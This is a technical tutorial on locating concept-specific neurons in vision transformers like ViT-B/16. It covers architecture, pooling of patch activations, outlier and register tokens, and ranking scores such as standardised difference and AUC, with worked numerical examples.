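# Finding the neurons that respond to a concept in vision transformers

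## Neurons in a vision transformer and what makes one specific to a concept

A vision transformer is a neural network that cuts an image into small square patches and processes them as a sequence, much as a language model processes a sequence of words. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) showed that, given enough training data, this design could match or beat the networks that then dominated image classification. Researchers now use it across computer vision. The network contains tens of thousands of neurons, each of which turns the data from a patch into a single number, called its activation. Some neurons have a high activation when the image shows a particular concept, meaning a property that a person can name and judge present or absent, such as a dog, rain or the colour green. Training does not label the neurons, so researchers have to search for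 the ones that respond to dogs.

Much of the interest in these neurons comes from wanting to check how a model reaches its answers. A classifier can label a bird correctly because of the water behind it, and then fail on the same bird over land. Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, want to recover a vision transformer's internal concepts in order to audit the model, diagnose such shortcuts and make targeted interventions. They report that intervening on concepts inside the model beat existing methods by 11.0% on Waterbird, a dataset that tests for this kind of shortcut. Their concepts are features that a second network learns from the first, so the result supports the aim but doesn't show that single neurons would be enough. Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2025), in *From Colors to Classes*, likewise expect learned features to reveal biases and shortcuts. Oikarinen,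 Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, mention safety and reliability as benefits of explaining neurons, but they find that goal too vague to measure, so they aim only to describe which inputs activate a neuron strongly and which do not. Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Prisma*, say that this kind of research has lagged behind in vision compared with language, partly because of a lack of tools. Their software, also called Prisma, gives access to the internal activations of more than 75 image and video models.

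Researchers studied single units before vision transformers existed. In 2009, Dumitru Erhan proposed characterising a unit by computing the input that maximises its activation (Feucht and Bau, 2024, *Neuron Interpretation*). Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, used real photographs instead. They examined a convolutional neural network (CNN), which slides small filters across an image, trained to sort 2.4 million pictures into 205 kinds of scene. Many units in the later layers responded to particular objects, even though the training data had no object labels. For each unit, crowd workers viewed the 60 images that activated it most, named a common theme and marked the images that didn't fit. For around 60% of the units in each layer, the theme fitted more than 75% of the images. Network Dissection, from 2017, instead scored units against a labelled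 dataset. Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, then described neurons in CLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions. The best known of these neurons responds to Spider-Man. OpenAI, which built CLIP, compared it to the "Halle Berry" neuron, a cell in the human brain that responded to photographs and sketches of the actress and to her written name. Feucht has reservations about the comparison, because CLIP's training task requires high-level meanings anyway and because Gabriel Kreiman, one of the neuroscientists behind the original finding, now doubts that line of work (Feucht and Bau, 2024). The Spider-Man neuron is in a convolutional version of CLIP, but Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022), in *What Do Vision Transformers Learn?*, found similarly abstract neurons in CLIP-trained vision transformers, including one for music and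 one for death.

### The architecture of ViT-B/16

ViT-B/16 is the "Base" size of the original vision transformer, with patches of 16 by 16 pixels. An image of height $H$ and width $W$ gives $N = HW/P^2$ patches of side $P$, so an image of 224 by 224 pixels gives

$$N = \frac{224 \times 224}{16^2} = 196,$$

a grid of 14 by 14. Each patch holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 colour values, and a learned linear map turns these into a vector of 768 numbers, the patch token. (That both figures are 768 is a coincidence of this model size; the "Large" model has tokens of width 1,024.) The model places one more learned vector, the class token, at the front of the sequence. It corresponds to no patch, and the classifier reads its prediction from the class token's final state. A learned position vector, which the model adds to each of the 197 tokens, carries the information about where in the image a patch lies.

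The tokens then pass through 12 blocks. With $\mathbf{z}_{\ell-1}$ for the tokens that enter block $\ell$, Dosovitskiy and colleagues write the block as

$$\mathbf{z}'_\ell = \mathrm{MSA}(\mathrm{LN}(\mathbf{z}_{\ell-1})) + \mathbf{z}_{\ell-1}, \qquad \mathbf{z}_\ell = \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{LN}(\mathbf{z}'_\ell)) + \mathbf{z}'_\ell .$$

LN normalises each token by rescaling it. MSA, multi-head self-attention, moves information between tokens. It computes a query, a key and a value for each token. The match between one token's query and another's key determines how much of the second token's value reaches the first. MLP is the feed-forward layer, which applies the same weights to each token separately. The plus signs mean that each layer adds its result to the tokens rather than overwriting them.

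Most of what follows concerns the feed-forward layer. For one normalised token $\mathbf{x}$ it computes

$$\mathbf{h} = \mathrm{GELU}(W_1\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_1), \qquad \mathbf{y} = W_2\mathbf{h} + \mathbf{b}_2 .$$

$W_1$ expands the 768 numbers to 3,072 and $W_2$ brings them back to 768. The 3,072 entries of $\mathbf{h}$ are the hidden units, and the activation of hidden unit $j$ is

$$h_j = \mathrm{GELU}(\mathbf{w}_j \cdot \mathbf{x} + b_j),$$

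where $\mathbf{w}_j$ is row $j$ of $W_1$. The function GELU$(u) = u\,\Phi(u)$, with $\Phi$ the cumulative normal distribution, leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and flattens large negative ones: an input of 2 gives 1.95 and an input of −2 gives −0.05. A hidden unit therefore works like a template. Its activation is high on tokens that point in the direction of $\mathbf{w}_j$, and the layer then adds column $j$ of $W_2$ to the token, in proportion to that activation.

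Twelve blocks with 3,072 hidden units each have 36,864 neurons in total. Each neuron has an activation on all 197 tokens, so an image produces about 7.3 million activations. The Large model has 98,304 neurons and the Huge model has 163,840.

The word "neuron" is ambiguous in vision transformers, a problem carried over from convolutional networks. Feucht and Bau point out that some researchers use it for a whole convolutional filter with its map of outputs across the image, while others call that a channel and use "neuron" for one position in the map. The first usage is the practical one in a vision transformer, because a hidden unit has the same weights at every patch. The same unit at patch 5 and patch 90 therefore counts as one neuron with two activations.

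### Where to read a neuron

Oikarinen and colleagues count any function of the input that returns a single number as a "unit", and a transformer block has several candidates.

| Place in the block | Numbers per token | Total over 12 blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Queries, keys and values | 3 × 768 | 27,648 |
| Feed-forward hidden units | 3,072 | 36,864 |
| Feed-forward outputs | 768 | 9,216 |
| Token as it leaves the block | 768 | 9,216 |

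The choice of units affects what a search can find. Ghiasi and colleagues started from random noise and adjusted the image step by step to raise one unit's activation, summed over the patches. For hidden units after GELU, the images showed edges and textures in early blocks and recognisable objects in deep ones. For queries, keys and values, they were mostly meaningless high-frequency patterns that looked alike in early and deep blocks. Their explanation is that 768 numbers must represent so many concepts that each number mixes several, whereas the wider hidden layer can keep them separate. This is a hypothesis, and the comparison behind it depends on how synthetic images look to people. A query unit whose synthetic image resembles noise might still separate photographs of dogs from other photographs.

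Dorszewski and colleagues instead study the 768 feed-forward outputs of each block, in four vision transformers with the Base dimensions. Output $i$ equals $\sum_j (W_2)_{ij} h_j + (\mathbf{b}_2)_i$, a weighted sum of all 3,072 hidden units plus a bias, so a hidden unit that responds only to dogs contributes to many outputs. Output 500 therefore has no counterpart among the hidden units, and a count of "dog neurons" in one set does not apply to the other.

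However, the two studies agree on how concepts change with depth. Dorszewski and colleagues found that colours were the main category of label in the first block and almost absent in the last, while labels for objects, animals and plants dominated the late blocks. The synthetic images of Ghiasi and colleagues show the same progression. The best candidates for a neuron specific to dogs are therefore likely to be in the late blocks, and those for green are likely to be earlier.

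A smaller decision is whether to read a hidden unit before or after its nonlinearity. GELU erases most of the difference between a mildly and a strongly negative input, and that difference can carry information. In their CLIP study, Goh and colleagues credit Nick Cammarata with discovering that negative values before the nonlinearity often have an interpretable meaning. The nonlinearity there was ReLU, which sets all negative values to zero. Reading after GELU has the advantage of recording what the neuron passes on to the rest of the network. From here on, "neuron" means a feed-forward hidden unit after GELU unless stated otherwise.

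### Coverage and selectivity

Suppose that each neuron has one activation per image and that a threshold divides the images into those on which the neuron is active and those on which it is not. Let $A$ be the set of images that activate the neuron and $C$ the set that show the concept. Then

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{|A \cap C|}{|C|}, \qquad \text{selectivity} = \frac{|A \cap C|}{|A|}.$$

Coverage is the share of the concept's images on which the neuron is active. Selectivity is the share of the neuron's active images that show the concept. In an example from Oikarinen and colleagues, six images show a dog, a cat, a second dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and a "pets" neuron is active on the first three.

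| Concept | Coverage | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | 2/2 = 1 | 2/3 = 0.67 |
| Cat | 1/1 = 1 | 1/3 = 0.33 |
| Pet | 3/3 = 1 | 3/3 = 1 |
| Animal | 3/6 = 0.5 | 3/3 = 1 |

This neuron has full coverage for "dog" but imperfect selectivity, because the cat activates it too. Only "pet" scores 1 on both measures for this neuron. A neuron that responds to a single breed and is active on only one of the two dogs has a selectivity of 1 for "dog" and a coverage of 0.5.

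Researchers use other, conflicting names for these quantities. Oikarinen and colleagues call coverage "precision" and selectivity "recall", because they treat the concept as a prediction of whether the neuron will be active. Zhou and colleagues treat the neuron as a detector of the concept and use "precision" to mean selectivity among the top 60 images.

Both numbers depend on more than the neuron itself. Selectivity varies with how common the concept is in the collection. For example, suppose a neuron is active on 90% of dog images and 5% of all others. If half the images show dogs, its selectivity is 0.45/(0.45 + 0.025), or about 0.95. If only 1% do, selectivity falls to 0.009/(0.009 + 0.0495), or about 0.15, although the neuron and its coverage are unchanged.

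A low selectivity or coverage score may reflect the threshold for counting a neuron as active more than the neuron itself. GELU almost never returns exactly zero, so a cut-off is needed, and a common choice is to count a neuron as active on a fixed fraction of images, such as the 5% where its activation is highest. In a collection of 10,000 images, every neuron is then active on 500. If only 100 images show a dog, selectivity for dogs cannot exceed 0.2, and if 2,000 do, coverage cannot exceed 0.25.

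### What "a dog neuron" can mean

Someone who calls a unit a dog neuron may be claiming that it responds to dogs, that it responds only to dogs, or that the model uses it to recognise dogs. Each claim requires different evidence.

A neuron that responds to dogs must be active on most dog images and on a smaller share of other images. Coverage alone cannot show this, because a neuron that is active on every image has a coverage of 1 for every concept. A neuron that responds only to dogs must have high selectivity on a varied collection of images. The collection should include cats, wolves, and the sofas and lawns on which dogs appear, since the neuron may respond to those too. A polysemantic neuron, which responds to several unrelated concepts, can meet the first requirement but not the second. *DUNE* (2026) gives the example of a unit that responds to dogs, violins and oceans.

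Whether the model uses the neuron depends on what happens after it in the network. Oikarinen and colleagues split a model at the neuron into a function from the image to the activation and a function from the activation to the output, and they argue that a full account may need a separate description of each. In the feed-forward layer, the row $\mathbf{w}_j$ and everything before it determine when neuron $j$ is active, while column $j$ of $W_2$ and everything after it determine how the activation affects the output. A neuron could be active on every dog and on nothing else, yet removing it would hardly change the model's answers if the later layers barely respond to what it adds. Ablation can rule this out by replacing the activation with another value and measuring the change in the output, whereas recording activations cannot, however many images are used.

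### Two directions of search

A researcher can start from a concept and look for its neurons, or start from a neuron and look for a label. Zhou and colleagues started from neurons and used their crowd workers to label them. Dorszewski and colleagues also started from neurons, but used an automatic method that gave each unit the best match among 20,000 common English words. They kept only labels that scored above the average for their layer, which left between 300 and 350 of the 768 units in a typical layer. In the first block of one model, "green" appeared 19 times, so a concept can have many neurons by this measure. A full list of labels may still not include the concept a researcher is looking for.

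Starting from the concept means choosing one, such as "dog", collecting images with and without dogs, and scoring all 36,864 neurons on how well they separate the two sets. Sparse probing, which Feucht and Bau describe for language models, is a related method. It trains a small classifier to detect one property, such as whether a text is in German, using very few neurons or even just one.

The two routes tend to go wrong in different ways. A label based on a neuron's strongest images is almost guaranteed to have good selectivity on those images, but the comparison leaves out the images that don't activate the neuron. "Animal" then looks like a perfect label for the pets neuron because everything that activates it is an animal, even though the bear, the monkey and the flamingo don't activate it. A search that starts from "dog" includes all the dogs, but it can mislead if the images without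 dogs are poorly chosen. If those are the bear, the monkey and the flamingo, the pets neuron has a coverage and a selectivity of 1 and looks like a perfect dog neuron. Adding the one picture of a cat lowers its selectivity to 0.67.

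## From a grid of patch activations to one number per image

Ranking neurons for a concept requires one score per neuron per image, but a neuron in ViT-B/16 has 197 activations on every image. Let $a_0$ be a neuron's activation on the class token and $a_1, \dots, a_N$ its activations on the $N = 196$ patch tokens. The patch activations form an activation map when arranged on their 14 by 14 grid. A pooling rule reduces the 197 activations to a single score $s$.

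### Four pooling rules

The common rules are the class token alone, the mean over patches, the maximum over patches, and the mean of the $k$ highest patches:

$$s_{\text{class}} = a_0, \qquad s_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{p=1}^{N} a_p, \qquad s_{\text{max}} = \max_{p} a_p, \qquad s_{\text{top-}k} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} a_{(i)},$$

where $a_{(1)} \ge a_{(2)} \ge \dots$ are the patch activations in descending order. The sum over patches, which Ghiasi and colleagues maximised to make their synthetic images, is $N$ times the mean and therefore ranks images of the same size identically.

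Each rule assumes something about where the concept appears. Reading the class token assumes that the network has already gathered the evidence there. The mean suits a concept that covers much of the image, while the maximum needs only one strongly active patch. The top-$k$ mean assumes that the concept covers roughly $k$ patches, and it equals the maximum when $k = 1$ and the mean when $k = N$. *Group Generalized Mean Pooling for Vision Transformer* (2022) builds on another compromise for image classification, the generalised mean $\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_p a_p^q\right)^{1/q}$, which is the ordinary mean at $q = 1$ and approaches the maximum as $q$ grows. Applying it to hidden units would first require removing GELU's negative values.

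Suppose a neuron has an activation of 3 on the 20 patches of an image that show a dog and 0 on the other patches. On a picture of a forest, it has an activation of 0.5 on every patch.

| Image | Mean | Maximum | Mean of top 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog on 20 patches | 0.31 | 3 | 3 |
| Forest on all 196 patches | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The forest image scores higher than the dog image under the mean, but lower under the maximum and the top-20 mean. The mean dilutes a subject's activations more when the subject covers fewer patches. GELU's negative outputs, which go down to about −0.17, can lower the mean further. If each of the 176 patches without the dog has an activation of −0.1, the mean for the dog image falls from 0.31 to 0.22, while the maximum and the top-20 mean stay at 3.

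The maximum is vulnerable to stray patches. Suppose a neuron exceeds its threshold by accident on 1% of patches. If patches were independent, the chance of at least one accident in an image of 196 patches would be $1 - 0.99^{196}$, or about 86%. Neighbouring patches resemble each other, so the true figure would be lower, but the maximum will still pick up many accidents.

Recent studies differ in how they reduce the grid to one number. In *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025) average over positions to find the images that most activate a neuron, and they also experiment with the maximum. They then enlarge the activation map to the size of the image to locate the concept within it. In *LINE*, Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues (2026) pool the maps of convolutional networks but treat the encoder layer of ViT-B/16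 as already one-dimensional. Since the encoder outputs a vector for every token, this still requires selecting a token or averaging, and anyone repeating the measurement has to know which was done.

Pooling is unnecessary when a neuron's activation map is compared with another map. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, look for neurons that behave alike in two separately trained models. They align the two models' maps to a common grid and correlate the activations position by position over the whole dataset. Network Dissection compares a neuron's map with an outline of the concept, as Zaigrajew and colleagues note in their review of earlier methods. A search with positive and comparison sets usually has only a yes-or-no label for each image, so it has to pool each map into one number.

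### Where the information sits in the network

Pooling over patches is most informative if a patch's activation reflects what that patch shows. Ghiasi and colleagues found that activation maps follow regions of the image in every layer except the last, even though attention lets every patch receive information from every other patch from the first block onwards. In a photograph of a lizard on a pebbly road, a layer 5 neuron that appears to respond to gravel is active on the road but not on the lizard. A layer 6 neuron is active on grass and snow but not on the wolf standing there. In the last layer, a neuron that responds to shopping carts has a nearly uniform map.

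They checked this pattern by blacking out patches. For each neuron, they took the images that activated it most and counted a patch as active if its activation exceeded 0.5. They blacked out all the inactive patches, then a growing share of the active ones, and counted how many patches were still active. If activations are local, blacking out 30% of the active patches should lower the count by about 30%. The count fell linearly in every layer except the last.

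Three further measurements concern ViT-B/16's predictions on ImageNet, a collection of photographs labelled with 1,000 classes. Top-1 accuracy is the share of images for which the highest-scoring class is correct, and top-5 accuracy is the share for which the correct class is among the five highest-scoring.

| Condition | Top-1 accuracy | Top-5 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 84.20% | 97.16% |
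| Class token kept apart until the last block | 78.61% | 94.18% |
| Classifier applied to one patch, average over positions | 75.75% | 90.99% |
| Classifier applied to one patch, best position | 80.16% | 95.65% |

In the second condition, the patches exchanged information only with each other for 11 blocks. Ghiasi and colleagues then inserted a class token that they had computed by running the network without any patches, so its value was the same for every image. The last block alone gave this token enough information for 78.61% accuracy. For the single-patch conditions, they took the classifier trained on the class token and applied it, without retraining, to the final state of one patch at a time. It still worked on most images, so by the end of the network almost any patch contains enough information to identify the main object. They interpret this as the last layer mixing the tokens,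 much like average pooling.

The 78.61% result shows that the model keeps most of its performance without the class token's earlier states, but those states may still contain information. *Artifacts and Attention Sinks* (2025) measures this more directly in the larger CLIP ViT-L/14 by training a linear classifier on each type of token at each layer. In the middle layers, the class token contained less information about the image's class than an ordinary patch token, and it overtook the patches only in the final layers. *Analyzing Vision Transformers for Image Classification in Class Embedding Space* (2023) found that patches do not depend on the class token. Blocking attention between patches reduced the rate at which the correct class was identifiable from patch tokens in the last block from 60.73% to 0.12%, while blocking attention between the patches and the class token left it unchanged.

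The class token enters the first block with the same value for every image and gets all its information about the image through attention. A neuron's activation on the class token in an early block is therefore a poor guide to what the neuron responds to. For example, a neuron that detects fur in block 4 may be active on every furry patch but never on the class token, so it would look unresponsive if scored by $s_{\text{class}}$.

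In the last block, by contrast, the feed-forward layer comes after the block's attention, so its neurons receive tokens that attention has already mixed. A map from block 12 therefore cannot show where the dog is, and the mean and maximum will tend to agree. The patch activations in this block also have no effect on the prediction, because no later attention can carry them to the class token, the only token the classifier reads. The class-token activation is therefore the relevant one in this block for studying what drives the model's answer.

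This argument depends on the model having a class token. Dosovitskiy and colleagues also trained a version that classifies from the average of the patches, and it performed about as well once they adjusted the learning rate. In such models the averaging happens after the last block. *Rethinking Global Average Pooling* (2026) applies the classifier's weights to each final patch token separately to get a map of the evidence for a class. It includes an example from Swin, a vision transformer that restricts attention to local windows. Last-layer maps can therefore be useful in models that average their patches, even if they are useless in models with a class token.

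Even in the middle of the network, a patch's activation partly reflects other patches. In *Vision Transformer Visualization*, Nguyen, Vuong and colleagues (2022) traced information through the attention weights and found that background patches also pick up information about the object, though less than the object's own patches. Their method leaves out the feed-forward layers, so it shows where information can travel but not how active a hidden unit is.

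Taking a maximum over all 197 tokens is also unwise. *Revisiting [CLS] and Patch Token Interaction in Vision Transformers* (2026) reports that the normalisation before attention brings the similarity between the class token and the patches close to zero. That measurement does not cover the input to the feed-forward layer, but if the tokens differ in the same way there, a neuron's typical activation on the class token may be far from its typical activation on patches, and one threshold would not fit both.

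### Outlier tokens

The activations of some patches have little to do with what those patches show. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) measured the norm of each final patch token, $\lVert \mathbf{z} \rVert = \sqrt{\sum_i z_i^2}$, in DINOv2, a family of vision transformers trained on images without labels. In the largest model, most norms were between 0 and 100, but 2.37% of tokens had norms above 150. These outliers had roughly ten times the usual norm, and on a grid of 196 patches they would make up four or five patches per image.

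The outliers separated from the other tokens around layer 15 of 40, and only after a third of training. They appeared on patches that closely resembled their neighbours, often in plain background. Darcet and colleagues trained linear models on single tokens to find out what information the outliers contained. These models recovered a patch's position 41.7% of the time from a normal token and 22.8% from an outlier. Outliers were also worse for reconstructing the patch's pixels. They were better for identifying the whole image, with an accuracy of 79.1% against 17.1% for normal tokens on a dataset of aircraft types. Darcet and colleagues conclude that the transformer recognises patches with little useful content and reuses their tokens to store information about the whole image.

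*Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues, 2026) repeated the tests on more models. The figures below are for classifying ImageNet pictures from a single token. OpenCLIP is an open version of CLIP, DeiT3 is trained on labelled images, and the final letter of a model's name gives its size, from S (small) to G (giant).

| Model | Class token | Normal patch | Outlier patch |
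|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-G | 81.56% | 50.04% | 68.33% |
| OpenCLIP-B | 75.77% | 59.22% | 69.48% |
| DeiT3-M | 81.08% | 69.18% | 78.96% |
| DINOv2-S | 74.81% | 55.61% | 57.00% |

Baxevanakis and colleagues defined outliers as the 2% of tokens with the highest norms, so every model has some by definition. DINOv2-S has no visible artifacts, so the small gap between its outliers and normal patches serves as a check on the other models. They also found that smaller models can be affected, since OpenCLIP-B had at least as many high-norm tokens as the much larger OpenCLIP-H. The loss of local information was less consistent. In OpenCLIP-B, outliers gave the exact position slightly more often than normal patches did (8.19% against 6.76%), although their average error was larger.

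The cause turns out to involve individual neurons. Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, found that outliers in OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 appear after the feed-forward layer of block 6, where fewer than ten neurons have consistently high activations on the outlier patches. They call these register neurons. To find them, they located the outlier positions $O_i$ in each of $M$ images and averaged every neuron's activation there,

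$$r_j = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \frac{1}{|O_i|}\sum_{p \in O_i} h_j(i, p),$$

then kept the ten neurons with the highest $r_j$. To test the result, they copied each register neuron's highest activation to a patch of their choice and set its other activations to zero. The outlier moved to the chosen patch. The same operation on random neurons had little effect.

How much outlier tokens distort pooling depends on which activations are pooled. The feed-forward layer normalises each token first, so a token with ten times the norm does not produce ten times the activation in a later hidden unit. Tokens read as they leave a block have not been normalised in this way, and outliers could supply almost every maximum. Among hidden units, the register neurons are the obvious problem. Suppose one has an activation of 12 on five patches of empty sky and 0 elsewhere. Its maximum is 12, four times that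 of the dog neuron in the earlier example. Its mean is 0.31 and its top-20 mean is 3, both the same as the dog neuron's, so neither rule can distinguish the two. Jiang and colleagues stress that the role of register neurons does not depend on the image's content. In a search, these neurons should therefore score high on both the positive and comparison sets, unless one set has more plain background.

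Other neurons may be active on an outlier because of the global information it contains. A dog neuron could then have its highest activation on a patch of sky in a picture of a dog. The image would still get a high score, but the map would show the dog in the wrong place.

### Registers and other remedies

Darcet and colleagues removed the outliers by adding a few learned tokens, called registers, to the input. The model can use them for storage and discards them at the end. They trained DINOv2, OpenCLIP and DeiT-III this way, and the high-norm patches disappeared from all three. One register was enough to remove the visible artifacts, though they used four. Accuracy on ImageNet hardly changed. A method that locates objects from patch features improved from 35.3% to 55.4% on a standard test with DINOv2, but got slightly worse with OpenCLIP.

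Training with registers produces a new model with different neurons, so it doesn't help explain an existing one. Jiang and colleagues instead add an empty token to a finished model and move the register neurons' activations onto it. With this test-time register, OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 kept its zero-shot accuracy of 71.3% on ImageNet. Setting the register neurons to zero reduced accuracy by about 20%, so the model needs the outliers somewhere. The test-time register also raised DINOv2's score for locating objects from 32.2% to 53.8%, close to the 56.2% of a model trained with registers. *Artifacts and Attention Sinks* makes a simpler repair by replacing the abnormal tokens with nearby normal ones in the final layers. With this change, CLIP ViT-L/14 returned a correct first result in 37.47% of searches on the COCO image collection, up from 35.33%.

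Researchers can often search for neurons without changing the model. They can compute the norm of every patch token, exclude tokens with norms above a cut-off, and pool the rest. The cut-off has to be based on the model's own distribution of norms. Darcet and colleagues used 150 for DINOv2, while Jiang and colleagues used 75 for OpenCLIP. Attention maps are less reliable for finding outliers. In DINOv2-L, Baxevanakis and colleagues saw patches that received heavy attention from the class token but did not have a high norm. If the model has registers, they should be left out of the pool because they don't correspond to any part of the image.

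### Matching the rule to the concept

For an object such as a dog, the best starting point is a top-$k$ mean in the later blocks, excluding the last. Object neurons are common there, and their activation maps still match the layout of the image. The value of $k$ should be close to the number of patches the object usually covers. If that number varies widely, the maximum is an alternative, provided the search has excluded outliers.

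Earlier blocks are better for finding neurons that respond to textures and colours, and the class token's activation is least useful there. The mean over patches works well for textures such as gravel or grass that fill much of the image. For a texture confined to an object, such as a zebra's stripes, the top-$k$ mean works better, as it does for objects.

For a scene such as a forest or a kitchen, which has no single location in the image, natural choices are the mean over patches in a late block or the class token in the last block. The same applies to abstract concepts such as music, for which CLIP has a neuron whose images share a theme but no particular object. Rain could be treated as a scene or as an object, since it may appear as streaks across the whole picture or as one wet umbrella.

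These recommendations are based on where activations occur, not on a direct comparison of the rules, so computing several scores is worthwhile. Storing all the activations of ViT-B/16 at four bytes per activation takes about 29 megabytes per image, or 29 gigabytes for 1,000 images. Pooling during the run reduces this to about 0.15 megabytes per image for each rule, so it is practical to keep all four scores and check whether the same neurons rank highest on each.

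## Combining images and ranking the neurons

Pooling leaves one activation per neuron per image. A researcher looking for a concept's neurons then has to combine these activations across many images, which takes four steps:

1. Collect $n_+$ images that show the concept (the positive set) and $n_-$ images that do not (the comparison set).
2. Run all of them through the model and record the pooled activation $s_{ij}$ of each neuron $j$ on each image $i$.
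3. Reduce each neuron's $n = n_+ + n_-$ activations to one ranking score.
4. Sort the neurons by this score and inspect the ones at the top.

For ViT-B/16 and 1,000 images, the second step produces a table with 1,000 rows and 36,864 columns, and the third turns each column into a single number. The choice of ranking score matters because reasonable scores can put the same two neurons in opposite orders. Take two invented neurons:

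| Neuron | Four positive images | Six comparison images |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0, 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 | 0.2, 0.1, 0.1, 0, 0, 0 |
| B | 6, 5, 5, 4 | 5, 4, 4, 4, 3, 3 |

A neuron that is weakly active on images of the concept and almost inactive on others is a better candidate than one that is strongly active on every image and slightly more active on images of the concept.

### Scores based on the size of activations

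The simplest score is the positive mean, a neuron's average activation on the positive set. The mean difference subtracts the average on the comparison set:

$$m_j^+ = \frac{1}{n_+}\sum_{i \in \text{pos}} s_{ij}, \qquad \Delta_j = m_j^+ - m_j^-.$$

The positive mean is 0.85 for A and 5 for B. It doesn't take other images into account, so any neuron that is always strongly active gets a high score. The register neurons in OpenCLIP, whose high activations don't depend on what the image shows, would rank near the top for every concept. The mean difference removes constant activity, but it still ranks B first, with 1.17 against 0.78 for A.

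B scores higher only because its activations are on a larger scale. That scale says little about the neuron's importance, since a neuron with small activations and large weights in its column of $W_2$ can affect the network as much as a neuron with the reverse. The standardised difference corrects for scale by dividing by the standard deviation $\sigma_j$ of the neuron's activations over all $n$ images:

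$$d_j = \frac{\Delta_j}{\sigma_j}.$$

The standard deviation is 0.39 for A and 0.90 for B, so A now ranks first, with a score of 1.99 to B's 1.30. Some researchers divide by the spread within the two sets instead. This gives larger scores (7.7 for A and 1.5 for B), but on the same images both methods always rank neurons with a positive difference in the same order.

Correlation is closely related. Let $c_i$ be 1 for positive images and 0 for comparison images, and let $p = n_+/n$ be the share of positives. The Pearson correlation between $s_{ij}$ and $c_i$ is then

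$$r_j = \sqrt{p(1-p)}\; d_j .$$

The square root is the same for every neuron, so correlation and the standardised difference produce the same ranking. In the example, $p = 0.4$ and the correlations are 0.97 and 0.64. Correlations from searches with different shares of positives are not comparable.

Dividing by the standard deviation can rank a neuron too low when its activations vary a lot among the positive images. Suppose neuron C has activations of 10, 1, 1 and 1 on the positive images and 0 on every comparison image. It separates the two sets perfectly, but the single high value inflates its standard deviation, so its correlation is 0.54, lower than B's.

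The mean difference remains popular because it takes little compute. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) list its absolute value among the usual ways to rank neurons in language models, along with mutual information and the weights of a trained classifier. Ranking by absolute value also picks out neurons that are less active when the concept is present. Gurnee and colleagues use the mean difference as a first filter, before training small classifiers on the remaining neurons.

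### Counting images and intersecting lists

Another approach lists the $m$ most active neurons on each positive image and counts how many lists each neuron appears on. This limits the influence of a single extreme image, since a neuron gains at most one count per image. It does not solve the problem of scale, because it still compares different neurons' activations directly. If A and B were the only neurons and $m = 1$, B would be on all four lists and A on none. B would also be on the lists of all six comparison images, so subtracting its rate there from its rate on the positives would reduce its score to zero. A researcher can avoid comparing neurons this way by giving each neuron its own threshold, such as the cutoff for its top 5% of activations, and counting the images on which its activation exceeds that threshold.

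Strict intersection keeps only the neurons that are on every list. It sounds like a demanding test of whether a neuron responds to the concept, but it mostly removes good neurons. Suppose a neuron is active on 90% of positive images, and treat the images as independent. Its chance of being active on all of 20 images is

$$0.9^{20} \approx 0.12,$$

so it fails 88% of the time. With 100 images, its chance falls to about 1 in 38,000. Adding images should improve a search, but here it empties the list. A single mislabelled photograph or a dog seen from an odd angle is enough to exclude a neuron.

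A rule that requires a neuron to be active on only 14 of the 20 images rejects far fewer good neurons. The neuron with 90% coverage passes it 99.8% of the time, while a neuron that is active on half of the positives passes about 6% of the time. Neither rule uses the comparison images, so a neuron that is active on every image passes both.

Pan, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *Finding and Editing Multi-Modal Neurons in Pre-Trained Transformer*, measured how many top-ranked neurons are shared across images. They studied LLaVA and InstructBLIP, two language models that accept images, and ranked neurons by how much they contributed to producing a particular noun. For each noun, they listed the 100 highest-ranked neurons on each of five images and counted how many were on all five lists. The share was over 20% in LLaVA and mostly over 40% in InstructBLIP, while an earlier method for choosing the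 neurons mostly gave less than 10% and 30% respectively. These rates are far above chance, and Pan and colleagues used them as evidence that the neurons are stable across images. But using this intersection to select neurons would discard a large part of each list after only five images.

### Scores based on the order of images

A neuron's scale has no effect if the score uses only the order in which the neuron ranks the images. The AUC is the probability that a random positive image activates the neuron more than a random comparison image. With $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equal to 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise,

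$$\text{AUC}_j = \frac{1}{n_+ n_-}\sum_{i \in \text{pos}}\;\sum_{k \in \text{comp}} \Big(\mathbf{1}[s_{ij} > s_{kj}] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}[s_{ij} = s_{kj}]\Big).$$

The example has 4 × 6 = 24 pairs. For A, the positive image has the higher activation in all of them, so the AUC is 1. For B, its activation is higher in 18 pairs, equal in 5 and lower in 1, so the AUC is 20.5/24, or 0.85. A neuron with no relation to the concept has an AUC of about 0.5.

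*Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition* (Bykov, Kopf and colleagues, 2023) introduces INVERT, a labelling method based on this score. For each neuron, INVERT averages the activation map by default and searches for the label with the highest AUC. The label can combine several concepts with AND, OR and NOT. A search for the neurons that respond to a concept uses the same formula but keeps the concept fixed and computes the AUC for every neuron. INVERT's version of the formula gives no credit for ties, which would lower B's AUC to 0.75. Exact ties are rare after GELU but common after ReLU, which outputs many zeros. A ReLU neuron that is never active would have an AUC of 0 under INVERT's formula and 0.5 with half credit for ties.

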